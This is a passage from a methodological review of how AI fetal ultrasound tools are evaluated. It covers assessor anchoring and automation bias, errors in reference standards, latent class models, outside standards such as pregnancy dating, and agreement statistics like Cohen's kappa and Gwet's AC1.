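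With so few participants, that gap could partly be chance (p = 0.07). Comparing findings on either side of the AI's cut-off gives clearer evidence. The tool flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, and findings just above that cut-off should look much like those just below it. Among radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately, 20% reported a finding just below the cut-off and 48% just above it. In the group that answered first, the shares were 25% and 40%.

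The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers afterwards. This could be a drawback in a clinic, since the AI was more accurate than they were on most measures. But it is useful for building a reference standard, because an answer recorded before the AI's appears is a blind label.

Anchoring also makes assessors agree more with one another. In the same experiment, kappa between radiologists was 0.55 when they saw the AI's answers immediately and 0.49 when they gave their own answers first. Two sonographers in *An Automated Framework for Large Scale Retrospective Analysis of Ultrasound Images* agreed on 94.7% of their assessments of fetal head images that software had retrieved, with a kappa of 0.87. They may have agreed because they were experienced, with 30 and 25 years in practice, or because the images were clear. But both started from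 the same software's choices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from blind labelling.

The effect can be much larger on an unfamiliar task. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from 65 ultrasound images. Their estimates agreed with an AI model's 35% of the time when they worked alone and 70% when they could see the model's estimates. With those estimates visible, two participants agreed with the model on every image, while another agreed on only 29%.

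Following the model was sensible, since the average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days. But if researchers had used the second set of estimates as the reference standard, the model's score would have doubled without any change to the model. Sonographers judge standard planes every day, so they may be harder to sway on that task.

Assessors also follow incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. On those mammograms, the proportion of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

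Experience protected readers more from AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. No comparable experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

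Researchers who save time by having experts confirm suggested labels can at least check how carefully the experts look. In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (2020), experts labelled cells on microscope slides unaided, then two weeks later with computer suggestions, some of them deliberately false. A fetal ultrasound study could include images that blinded assessors had already rejected and count how many the experts accept.

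### What confirmation leaves out

Suppose an AI system saves 100 images and a specialist accepts 93. The positive predictive value is 93%, whether the system missed 7 other good images or 700. Sensitivity would be 93% (93/100) with 7 misses but 12% (93/793) with 700. The study cannot measure sensitivity because nobody reviewed the unsaved images.

Reviewing a random sample of the images the system did not choose gives an estimate of how many good ones it missed. Suppose the system chose 100 images from an archive of 10,100, and a specialist finds 4 good images in a sample of 200 from the rest. That is only 2%, but it implies about 200 misses among the 10,000 unchosen images and a sensitivity of about 32%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 16% to 54%, so a useful estimate would need a much larger sample.

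In *Implementing focused echocardiography and AI-supported analysis in a population-based survey in Lesotho*, the AI could analyse 628 of 754 heart ultrasound recordings. A cardiologist confirmed 514 of its results unchanged and another 100 after corrections, together 98% of those analysed. The team also reviewed all 126 recordings that the AI had not analysed and found that a person could assess 46 of them. The AI had therefore produced a usable result, sometimes with corrections, for 614 of 660 readable recordings, or 93%.

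Another solution is to count the planes that a scan should contain. In *Exploring a new paradigm for the fetal anomaly ultrasound scan*, Matthew, Skelton and colleagues (2021) scanned 23 pregnant women twice, once manually and once with AI that saved the images automatically. Both scans aimed for the same 13 planes. The AI analysis covered 20 of the women, and the AI saved satisfactory images for 191 of the 260 expected views (73%), while the manual scans achieved 294 of 299 (98%). On the four core views used for measurement, the AI achieved 93% and the manual scans 98%.

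If the researchers had reviewed only what the AI saved, they would not have counted any of the 69 missing views for which it saved nothing. The 73% is closer to a sensitivity, though it measures the operator and the software together. During the AI scans, a traffic-light display showed the operator which planes the system had captured, and a green light could encourage the operator to move on too soon.

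Judging each saved image was still a form of confirmation, because the software offered up to five candidates per plane and the sonographer who had done the scan picked the best one for the report. A system that can offer five frames per plane should do better than one limited to a single frame.

### Comparing images side by side

Matthew and colleagues also had a third sonographer compare the AI's image with the manual one for each core view, without knowing which was which. For the transventricular plane, the results split evenly between the AI image, the manual image and a tie. For the femur, the sonographer preferred the manual image in 69% of pairs and the AI's in 19%.

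*AI supported fetal echocardiography with quality assessment* (Taksoee-Vester, Mikolaj and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach with a larger panel. The software chose images of eight heart views from recordings of 100 routine scans in Denmark. Between 10 and 17 sonographers and fetal medicine experts compared 192 pairs of images, 24 for each view, without knowing which came from the software. They rated the two images equal in 44.8% of votes, preferred the sonographer's in 36.5%, and preferred the software's in 18.7%. Agreement among the raters (kappa) ranged from 0.33 to 0.55 across the views, so a single rater could easily have given a different result.

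In a side-by-side comparison, assessors do not know the source of each image and do not have to set a threshold for "acceptable". But two poor images can tie, so a vote of "equal" does not mean that either meets the protocol. The method also needs an image from both the software and the sonographer. In 31% of the Danish scans, only the software saved a view of the aortic arch, which the protocol did not require, so those images could not be compared.

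## What errors in the reference standard do to the results

Even a careful panel gets some labels wrong. Those errors can lower or raise an AI system's score, depending mostly on whether the AI and the assessor tend to mislabel the same images.

### Independent errors

Suppose an AI system and an assessor each judge 4,000 saved images, of which 90% are truly acceptable. Each accepts 95% of the acceptable images and rejects 95% of the unacceptable ones. Their errors are independent within each of these two groups, so the AI is no more likely to misjudge an image that the assessor got wrong than one the assessor got right.

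| Truth | Assessor's label | Images | AI accepts | AI rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acceptable | 3,420 | 3,249 | 171 |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 380 | 19 | 361 |

The researchers cannot see the first column. They know only that the assessor accepted 3,440 images and that the AI accepted 3,250 of those, so its apparent sensitivity is 94.5%. The assessor rejected 560 images and the AI rejected 370 of those, so its apparent specificity is 66.1%, although its true specificity is 95%.

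Measured specificity falls because 180 of the 560 images that the assessor rejected were fine. The AI correctly accepted 171 of these, and they make up most of the 190 images that the study would report as wrongly accepted. Measured sensitivity barely changes because only 20 of the 3,440 images that the assessor accepted were bad.

To calculate this for other cases, let P be the share of truly acceptable images, Seₐ and Spₐ the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and Seᵣ and Spᵣ those of the reference, here the assessor. With independent errors:

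apparent sensitivity = [P × Seₐ × Seᵣ + (1 − P) × (1 − Spₐ) × (1 − Spᵣ)] / [P × Seᵣ + (1 − P) × (1 − Spᵣ)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − P) × Spₐ × Spᵣ + P × (1 − Seₐ) × (1 − Seᵣ)] / [(1 − P) × Spᵣ + P × (1 − Seᵣ)]

The numerator of the first formula covers the images that both the AI and the assessor accept, rightly or wrongly. The denominator covers all the images that the assessor accepts. The second formula does the same for rejections.

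The damage depends heavily on prevalence. This table keeps the AI and the assessor at 95% and changes only the share of acceptable images:

| Truly acceptable | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent specificity of a perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| 70% | 93.0% | 85.2% | 89.1% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| 97% | 94.9% | 38.3% | 37.0% |

In a good department, where nearly every saved image is acceptable, most of the assessor's rejections are mistakes. When 97% of images are acceptable, the perfect AI scores slightly lower than the imperfect one, because good images that the imperfect AI and the assessor both wrongly reject count as agreement.

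The imperfect AI's raw agreement is 90.5% in every row. At 90% prevalence, its Cohen's kappa is 0.61. At the same prevalence, a perfect AI would agree with this assessor on 95% of the images and reach a kappa of only 0.76. The right comparison for the 0.61 is therefore 0.76, not 1.

It may be optimistic to assume that an assessor is right 95% of the time. Sonographers agree on roughly 80% of verdicts about a whole image. If two equally good assessors err independently, and equally often on acceptable and unacceptable images, that agreement implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time. If 90% of images are acceptable, a perfect AI measured against one such assessor would have an apparent specificity of about 47%.

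### Shared errors

The AI and the assessor are unlikely to make independent errors, because some ultrasound images are harder to read than others. Suppose one image in ten is blurred, and the AI and the assessor each get 32% of the blurred images and 2% of the clear ones wrong. Each is then wrong on 5% of all images. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on about 1.1% of images, roughly four times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent across all images.

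An AI can also learn its labellers' habits during training. If those sonographers tend to accept femur images with too little magnification and also label the test images, the AI is scored as correct when it accepts such images too.

The next table returns to the 4,000 images and the 95% assessor, and compares four AI systems:

| AI system | True sensitivity and specificity | Agreement | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Kappa |
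|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 67.9% | 0.76 |
| Errs independently of the assessor | 95% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 66.1% | 0.61 |
| Shares half of the assessor's errors | 95% | 95.0% | 97.1% | 82.1% | 0.79 |
| Shares all of the assessor's errors and adds as many of its own | 90% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 0.81 |

The last system is wrong about 400 images, but it agrees with the assessor exactly as often as the perfect system does and has a higher kappa. Its apparent sensitivity and specificity are both above their true value of 90%. A hospital choosing among the four systems by kappa would therefore buy the worst one.

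The table comparing AI answers with assessor answers doesn't show which situation applies. Researchers can reduce the risk by taking test labels from assessors who didn't label the training images, preferably at another hospital. This does little about blurred images, which are hard for everyone, so it also helps to report results separately by image quality, provided that whoever graded the quality didn't see either set of answers.

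### Working backwards from a known error rate

If researchers know how often the assessor errs, they can reverse the calculation. With independent errors, the AI's true specificity is

Spₐ = (Seᵣ × share of images the AI rejects − share only the AI rejects) / (Seᵣ − share the assessor accepts).

In the example, the AI rejects 14% of the images, it alone rejects 4.75%, and the assessor accepts 86%. An assessor sensitivity of 95% gives (0.95 × 0.14 − 0.0475) / (0.95 − 0.86), which is 0.95, the right answer. The assessor's specificity does not enter this formula. It matters for the AI's sensitivity:

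Seₐ = (Spᵣ × share of images the AI accepts − share only the AI accepts) / (Spᵣ − share the assessor rejects).

Researchers rarely know the assessor's error rates precisely, so the sensible course is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation for each plausible value. (The name has nothing to do with sensitivity in the diagnostic sense.) Using the same 4,000 images:

| Assumed sensitivity of the assessor | Corrected specificity of the AI |
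|---|---|
| 100% | 66.1% |
| 99% | 70.1% |
| 98% | 74.8% |
| 97% | 80.3% |
| 96% | 86.9% |
| 95% | 95.0% |

An uncertainty of five percentage points in the assessor's accuracy leads to an uncertainty of 29 points in the AI's specificity. But the AI's sensitivity is well determined, because it stays between 94.5% and 97.0% for any assessor specificity from 80% to 100%. A study like this can therefore support a fairly firm claim about how often the AI accepts good images, but not about how often it catches bad ones.

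An assumed assessor sensitivity of 94% would give the AI a specificity of 105%. An impossible value like this means that the assumed error rate is wrong, that the errors are not independent, or that chance has distorted a small sample. For the AI that shares half of the assessor's errors, the formula gives 120% even with the correct assessor sensitivity. If an AI shares fewer of the errors, the result can be too high but still look reasonable.

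One source of plausible error rates is a smaller set of images that a panel has discussed in detail, as in the retinal study by Krause and colleagues. Asking an assessor to read the same images twice takes less effort, but it reveals only random slips, because someone who always misapplies the magnification rule will make the same mistake both times.

### Latent class models

A latent class model is used to estimate everyone's error rates at once, including the assessor's, without a trusted answer for any image. It treats each image's true category as hidden (latent) and fits the error rates that best explain the observed pattern of agreements and disagreements.

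One AI and one assessor at one hospital do not provide enough information to estimate the error rates of both. Their answers fill a table of four cells, and because the cells add up to a known total, only three of the counts are free to vary. The model has five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates each for the AI and the assessor. Many combinations of these fit equally well. The answers on the 4,000 images could come from two raters who are each right 95% of the time, from a perfect assessor and an AI with 66.1% specificity, or from a perfect AI and an assessor with 66.1% specificity. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, and collecting more images from the same hospital would not help.

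Hui and Walter found a way round this in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980). They used the same two tests in two populations with different prevalences. Suppose a second hospital also supplies 4,000 images, of which only 60% are acceptable:

| | Both accept | Only the AI accepts | Only the assessor accepts | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 3,250 | 190 | 190 | 370 |
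| Hospital B | 2,170 | 190 | 190 | 1,450 |

If the assessor were always right, the AI's specificity would be 66% at hospital A and 88% at hospital B. The method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both places, so it can reject that explanation. The two tables supply six free counts, and there are now six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. Only one sensible solution remains, with every error rate at 5%. (A mirror-image solution also fits, in which both raters are nearly always wrong. Researchers rule it out by assuming that the raters do better than chance.)

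The assumption of equal error rates may not hold, because a hospital that saves more bad images may also save more borderline ones, which are harder to judge. The assumption can't be tested with these data, since six counts are just enough to determine six unknowns. If the two prevalences are nearly the same, the second hospital adds almost no information.

More raters can take the place of a second hospital. Three people who each accept or reject an image can produce eight patterns of answers, hence seven free counts for seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene, in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (1979), gave a practical method for any number of raters, which works roughly as follows:

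1. Start with the votes. An image that two of three assessors accept counts, for now, as two-thirds acceptable.
2. Treat those fractions as the truth and calculate the prevalence and each assessor's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each image is acceptable, giving more weight to the assessors who appear more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

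Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Suppose 90% of images are acceptable, three assessors are each right 95% of the time, and one accepts an image while two reject it. The probability of these votes is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 if the image is acceptable and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 if it is unacceptable. Weighting these probabilities by 0.9 and 0.1, the model gives the image a 32% chance of being acceptable, even though the majority rejected it.

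The model's estimate can also go against the majority. If the assessor who accepted the image is right 99% of the time and the two who rejected it are right only 90% of the time, the chance that it is acceptable rises to 92%. This improves on simple voting when one assessor really is better, and the researchers do not need to know beforehand which one.

However, these standard models assume that raters' errors are independent given the true label. When raters share errors, their agreement on wrong answers inflates the models' estimates of their accuracy. Suppose the AI and the assessor at both hospitals are still right 95% of the time, but half of each one's errors fall on images the other also gets wrong. The Hui–Walter method would then estimate that both are right 97.4% of the time. The fitted model would also reproduce both tables exactly, so checking its fit would not reveal the problem.

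A model can include errors shared between raters, but each pair of raters whose errors are linked adds at least one parameter to estimate. Four raters give 15 free counts for nine basic unknowns, which leaves room for some of these extra parameters. But different assumptions about which raters share errors can fit the data about equally well and give different accuracies. Bayesian versions supplement the data with prior estimates, for example that the assessor's sensitivity probably lies between 85% and 97%. The results then depend partly on those estimates, so a study should show how much the results change when the estimates change.

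### Scores that include doubt about the labels

Researchers can also include uncertainty about the correct label in the score. Lionetti and colleagues' soft scores do this using the raw fraction of positive votes. A latent class model provides a better-informed estimate. For the three equally good assessors above, the model gives an image accepted by two of them a 99.4% chance of being acceptable and an image accepted by only one a 32% chance, whereas the raw fractions are 67% and 33%.

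Researchers can use these probabilities to draw many possible answer keys. An image with a 32% chance of being acceptable is labelled acceptable in about 32% of the keys. The researchers score the AI against every key and report how much the scores vary, along with the usual uncertainty from the limited number of images. If the AI beats a rival in 99% of the keys, doubt about the labels probably does not explain its lead, but it might if the AI wins in only 60%.

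This does not recover the AI's true accuracy, because each key still contains wrong labels and even a perfect system would score below 100% against it. Adding the AI's answers to the model would reduce that problem, but those answers would then influence the key the AI is scored against, which is risky if it was trained on labels from the same assessors.

### Pregnancy dating as an outside standard

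All these methods still depend on people's judgements of the same images. A study can avoid this only by comparing the AI with something independent of those judgements, such as a measurement made months earlier. This is possible for gestational age, the age of the pregnancy, which is easiest to establish early, when fetuses of the same age differ little in size. An AI system can estimate the age later in the pregnancy, when the task is harder, and researchers can compare its answer with the early estimate plus the time elapsed since.

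Contemporary OB/GYN's *How AI can improve antenatal estimation of gestational age* (2024) describes a study of this design by Stringer and colleagues. The study determined the true gestational age from early vaginal scans, using crown–rump length, the distance from the top of the fetus's head to its bottom. Between 14 and 27 weeks, novices using an AI tool dated the pregnancies about as accurately as expert sonographers taking standard measurements, with average errors of 3.2 days for the AI and 3.0 days for the experts.

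Google's 2026 study, by Angelica Willis and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, took a similar approach with pregnancies of 16 to 36 weeks. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports that five operators with no ultrasound experience recorded "blind sweeps", moving the probe across the abdomen in a set pattern without interpreting the picture. The evaluation included 192 women in Chicago and 193 in Nairobi. The researchers had already adapted the model with scans from another 120 women in Chicago, so Nairobi was the better test of its performance at a new site.

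The AI's estimates were off by 4.2 days on average (4.1 in Chicago and 4.3 in Nairobi), compared with 4.5 days for standard clinical assessment. Willis and colleagues set out to show that the AI was at most one day worse, and it comfortably met that target.

The standard in such a study still contains human judgement. AuntMinnie does not report how the 2026 team established the true ages, but Lee, Willis and colleagues (2022), in an earlier Google study, counted forward from the estimate at each woman's initial exam. If the newer study did the same, its reference ages also began with a clinician's estimate. In an early scan, a sonographer freezes a frame with the fetus in a suitable position, marks the crown and the rump, and converts the length to an age with a formula that other researchers derived from other pregnancies. A mistake at that first scan stays in the standard for the rest of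 the pregnancy.

The judgement comes from a different image, though, usually taken on a different day. A bad angle or a misplaced caliper at 12 weeks has no obvious connection with a blurred sweep at 28 weeks, so the errors are much closer to independent than when an AI and an assessor look at the same image.

### How large the error in an early date is

*Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence* (Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues, 2026) estimated the error in first-trimester dates. At King's College Hospital in London, two sonographers independently measured the crown–rump length in each of 285 pregnancies. An AI system from GE Healthcare also dated each pregnancy twice from live video, while the operator moved the probe freely instead of looking for a standard plane.

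A simple comparison treats the average of the two sonographers' dates as the truth, and by that measure a single AI estimate was off by 2.1 days on average. Eisenkolb and colleagues then fitted a measurement error model, which is like a latent class model but for numbers instead of categories. It treats the true age as unknown and each sonographer's date as the sum of the true age, a personal tendency to measure long or short, and a random error. The AI's estimates have the same two error components, plus a constant offset and a deviation specific to each fetus.

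The repeated measurements let the model separate these sources of error. A single crown–rump date was off by an estimated 0.8 days, and a single AI estimate by 1.8 days. The average of two AI estimates was off by 1.6 days, compared with 2.0 in the simple comparison. Most of the sonographers' error came from random slips, and little came from differences between sonographers.

The AI's dates differed from the sonographers' by 1.3 days on average, and the data could not show which were off. Eisenkolb and colleagues therefore assumed that crown–rump dates are right on average. The data also could not show what caused the deviation particular to each fetus, so they gave two estimates of the AI's error. If the deviation is AI error, a single AI estimate is off by 1.8 days. If the AI and the sonographers are picking up legitimately different information about the fetus, the figure is 1.2 days.

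The paper attributes the drop from 2.1 to 1.8 days to error in the crown–rump dates, but its own figures suggest that this error explains only a small part of the drop. The model's 1.8 days measures the scatter of the AI's estimates and leaves out their 1.3-day offset, on the grounds that recalibration could remove it. If the errors are normally distributed, removing only the sonographers' error would lower the AI's average error by less than 0.1 days. Most of the remaining drop comes from leaving out the offset.

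An error of this size would barely change Google's result. If early dates were as precise as those at King's, an AI that was off by 4.2 days against the standard would be off by about 4.1 days against the truth. An outside standard only has to be much more precise than the system under test and have errors unrelated to the system's.

A less precise standard would be a greater problem for a comparison between an AI and sonographers. Suppose the AI's true error averages 3 days and the sonographers' averages 4.5, but the standard has random errors with a standard deviation of 5 days. The measured errors would average 5.0 and 6.0 days, so the gap would shrink from 1.5 days to 1.0. Random error in the standard makes the two methods look more alike, which can favor the conclusion that the AI is "not much worse" in a study designed to show this.

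The estimate from King's also leaves out natural differences in growth. If a fetus is small at 12 weeks, both sonographers will underestimate its age, and they can agree closely on the wrong date. If it is still small at 28 weeks, an AI that relies on size may repeat the error and appear to be right.

Pregnancies conceived by in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) could provide a more accurate reference for gestational age, because the date of conception is known. Eisenkolb and colleagues left out the 22 women in their sample who had conceived by IVF, noting that the evidence on early growth in such pregnancies is inconsistent and that growth may depend on the method of conception and the type of embryo transfer. An exact date is of limited use if the fetuses grow differently from those on whom clinics will use the AI.

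The timing of the reference scan affects what a study can show. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, a protocol, describes plans to recruit 969 women at 13 health facilities in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. At the first visit, between 11 and 13 weeks, a trained sonographer takes the reference measurements, and a midwife then dates the pregnancy with the AI. Any disagreement between the two at that visit is partly due to the sonographer's error. The women return between 14 and 27 weeks, when the date from the first visit can serve as the reference standard in place of a measurement taken that day.

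### Diagnosis after birth

The natural outside standard for the anomaly scan as a whole is whether the baby has the condition the scan is meant to detect. PROMETHEUS, a trial of AI-assisted scanning, used follow-up after birth to check this. A surgeon or heart specialist who examines the baby does not rely on the assessors' opinion of a saved image.

A reference standard based on pregnancy outcomes also has gaps. Babies who seem healthy may never have a detailed examination, so if the scan and the newborn check both miss a mild heart defect, the scan's normal result is counted as correct. This makes the scan's sensitivity look too high. When a pregnancy ends before birth and there is no post-mortem examination, the scan's own diagnosis may be the only one available.

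Anomalies are also uncommon. If 2% of the fetuses in a study have one, a thousand scans would include 20 cases. If the AI-assisted scans detected 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 53% to 89%. Only the affected pregnancies can be used to estimate sensitivity, whereas every scan can be used to assess image quality.

Diagnosis after birth can also be used to check whether a sonographer detected a defect, but not whether the saved images were good, which is what assessors judge. A sonographer can detect a defect and save a poor image of it, or save six excellent images of a fetus whose defect is in a part they don't show. Bardi and colleagues scored images from first-trimester scans that had detected 100% of the anomalies that can be diagnosed in the first trimester. They had therefore expected most images to pass, but averaged over the 12 organs, only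 57% of the image sets reached the required quality score.

They attribute the low scores to the fetus being very active at 12 to 13 weeks. A sonographer watching the live picture can rule out a large hole in the abdominal wall or a greatly enlarged bladder in moments, but saving a well-aligned still image of the same region takes longer. The low scores therefore partly reflected the difficulty of documenting the scan.

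The 100% detection rate comes from the whole cohort, whereas the experts scored only 64 of the 850 image sets that the six sonographers submitted, so the comparison does not link the quality of any particular image to a missed or detected anomaly. The rate also excludes conditions not yet visible at the first-trimester scan, which aims mainly to find severe defects. Subtler problems of the face or heart may well need better views. For the anomalies included in the 100%, though, an AI system that raised every image to the required standard could not have improved detection.

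## Statistics for agreement on categories

Most plane studies have no outside standard, so they can measure only agreement. Several formulas reduce the four-cell table of AI and assessor verdicts to a single figure, and their results can differ widely. An AI system that agrees with an assessor on 90 of 100 images may have a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 or of 0.44, depending on how many images each rejects.

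### Two studies with 90% agreement

Suppose that in each of two studies, an AI system and an assessor accept or reject the same 100 images. In study A, each accepts 50 images, and in study B, each accepts 90.

| | Both accept (a) | Only the AI accepts (b) | Only the assessor accepts (c) | Both reject (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Study B | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the formulas below, n is the number of images, pₒ is the observed agreement, and π is the share of images accepted, averaged over the two raters. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the agreement the two raters would reach if they kept their acceptance rates but ignored the images.

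| Measure | Formula | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (pₒ) | (a + d) / n | 90% | 90% |
| Positive agreement | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 90% | 94% |
| Negative agreement | 2d / (2d + b + c) | 90% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 2pₒ − 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (pₒ − g) / (1 − g), where g = 2π(1 − π) | 0.80 | 0.88 |

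All six measures give similar results when the categories are balanced. In study B, where good images far outnumber the rest, as they do in most hospital archives, the measures range from 0.44 to 0.94.

### Percent agreement, overall and by category

From percent agreement, a clinician can tell how likely a colleague is to give the same verdict. But a rater can score well without examining the images, like the program that accepted every image. The University of York's teaching notes *Cohen's Kappa* compare two invented observers with a third who says "no" to 80 of 100 cases. Each agrees with the third on 80 cases, although one finds half of the third observer's "yes" cases and the other says "no" to everything.

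Calculating agreement separately for each category reveals the second observer's failure, because that observer's agreement on "yes" is zero. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) recommends reporting positive and negative agreement for this reason. In study B, each rater rejected 10 images, and 5 of these were the same, so negative agreement is 50%. This means that when one rater rejects an image, there is an even chance that the other rejects it too. Negative agreement treats neither rater as the truth, whereas specificity assumes the assessor is always right. Positive agreement has the same formula as the F1 score, so many computer science papers already report it under that name.

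Neither figure corrects for chance. A program that accepted 90% of images at random would reach about 90% positive agreement with the assessor in study B, so the observed 94% is less impressive than it sounds. Negative agreement is also often based on very few images. The AI rejected 5 of the 10 images the assessor rejected, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76%.

### Cohen's kappa

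Kappa is the agreement two raters reach beyond chance, divided by the most they could reach beyond chance. In study B, two raters who each accepted 90% of images at random would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they would agree on 82%. The real raters agreed on 90%, which is 8 of the possible 18 points above chance, so kappa is 0.44. In study A, chance agreement is only 50%, so the same 90% agreement is 40 of the possible 50 points, and kappa is 0.80.

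Of the two invented observers in the York notes, the one who looked has a kappa of 0.37 and the one who always said "no" has a kappa of 0.

Kappa can also be calculated from negative agreement when both raters reject the same share of images. A rater who rejects one image in ten at random will match 10% of the assessor's rejections. Negative agreement in study B was 50%, which is 40 of the possible 90 points above chance, so kappa is again 0.44. When most images are good, a low kappa therefore means that the two raters mostly reject different images.

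With more than two categories, the calculation of chance agreement multiplies the two raters' rates for each category and adds up the products. An approximate standard error, from which the 95% interval extends 1.96 times in each direction, is

SE = √[pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n] / (1 − pₑ).

This gives 0.68 to 0.92 for study A and 0.12 to 0.77 for study B. The number of images and the number of disagreements are the same, but the interval is nearly three times as wide. (Like the earlier intervals, these assume independent images.)

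The main complaint about kappa is that it changes with prevalence even when the raters do not. The AI and the assessor in the earlier example, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, agree on 90.5% of images at any prevalence. The University of York notes derive kappa for this situation:

κ = P(1 − P) / [P(1 − P) + q(1 − q) / (1 − 2q)²],

where P is the share of truly acceptable images and q is the chance that a rater is right. With q at 0.95, kappa is 0.81 when half the images are acceptable, 0.61 at 90% and 0.33 at 97%. A reader who compares kappas from two hospitals may be comparing how many bad images each one saves. Errors in the reference standard lower kappa too.

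Differences in strictness affect kappa less, and in an unexpected direction. If all ten disagreements in study B were images that only the AI accepted, the AI would clearly be the more lenient rater, but kappa would rise slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46, because raters with different acceptance rates agree less often by chance.

### Prevalence-adjusted kappa

The adjusted version sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the raters do, which reduces the formula to 2pₒ − 1. It equals the kappa they would have had if both had accepted half the images and agreed as often as they did. For two categories, it adds no information to percent agreement, and it stays at 0.80 in study B even though the raters shared only half of their rejections.

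Several statisticians invented this measure independently. AgreeStat's handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* calls its general form the Brennan–Prediger coefficient. It sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. Critics have objected that a researcher can raise the score by adding categories. If an AI and an assessor agree on 84% of plane names, the coefficient is 0.76 with three planes on the list and 0.83 with thirteen, even if ten of the thirteen never occur. The chapter dismisses the objection because padding the list would be misconduct. But a fetal study can have legitimate reasons for a long list, even though a few common planes may make up most of its images.

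### The case for AC1

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argued that kappa uses the wrong definition of chance agreement. In Gwet's view, raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and they guess on only some of the images. Two sonographers who both accept a clear image of the fetal head have therefore not agreed by chance, however common good images are in their department.

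Gwet estimates chance agreement in three steps:

1. If a rater guesses between two categories, the two raters will agree half the time.
2. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π). This equals 1 when the verdicts split evenly and approaches 0 when nearly all of them fall into one category.
3. Half of that, 2π(1 − π), is the estimated chance agreement.

Under AC1's assumptions, the raters in study B guess on 36% of images and agree by chance on 18%, so AC1 is 0.72/0.82, or 0.88. With more than two categories, chance agreement is the sum of π(1 − π) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one.

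Gwet illustrates kappa's failure with an example in which two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both raters classify 118 people as positive, they disagree on the other 7, and they never agree on a negative. They agree on 94.4% of people, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers contrary to intuition. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

The AgreeStat chapter also objects that the expected agreement in kappa is a real probability only if the two raters' answers are statistically independent, which is implausible for trained raters looking at the same image.

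### The case for kappa

Citations of Gwet's paper on AC1 rose from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021, according to *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023). Vach and Gerke also report that some researchers faced criticism for still using kappa, and they think that criticism is misplaced.

AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same acceptance rate π will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, while kappa compares it with expected agreement. When one category dominates, agreement is easier to reach, so 90% agreement should count for less. It does in kappa, but in AC1 it counts for more.

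If two raters each accept 90 of 100 images and never reject the same one, they agree on 80 images, the lowest number possible with those acceptance rates. Kappa is then −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

Gwet also showed mathematically that AC1 has less bias than competing coefficients. Vach and Gerke reply that the "true" value in that proof comes from the same guessing model that produced AC1, so one would expect AC1 to be closest to it.

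The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gwet's two raters made seven "negative" calls in total, but never both called the same person negative. A coefficient near zero is therefore right for someone who wants to know whether the raters can find the same negatives, while the 94.4% raw agreement is enough for someone who only wants to know how often they give the same answer. Gwet has a good point that kappa does not measure guessing, but AC1 doesn't measure it either, because its estimate of guessing is inferred from the balance of the verdicts.

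For fetal images, the argument from Vach and Gerke carries more weight because a quality check exists to find the bad images. Two programs that each accepted 95% of images at random would have an AC1 of about 0.90. The same problem affects the AC1 values above 0.80 in the French FLASH study, where nearly all the images met most of the criteria. If both raters pass a criterion 91% of the time, random scoring gives an AC1 of 0.80. The FLASH raters were obviously not scoring at random, and they agreed on most images, but we can't tell from their AC1 values whether they would have picked out the same faulty ones.

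### One bladder in thirty videos

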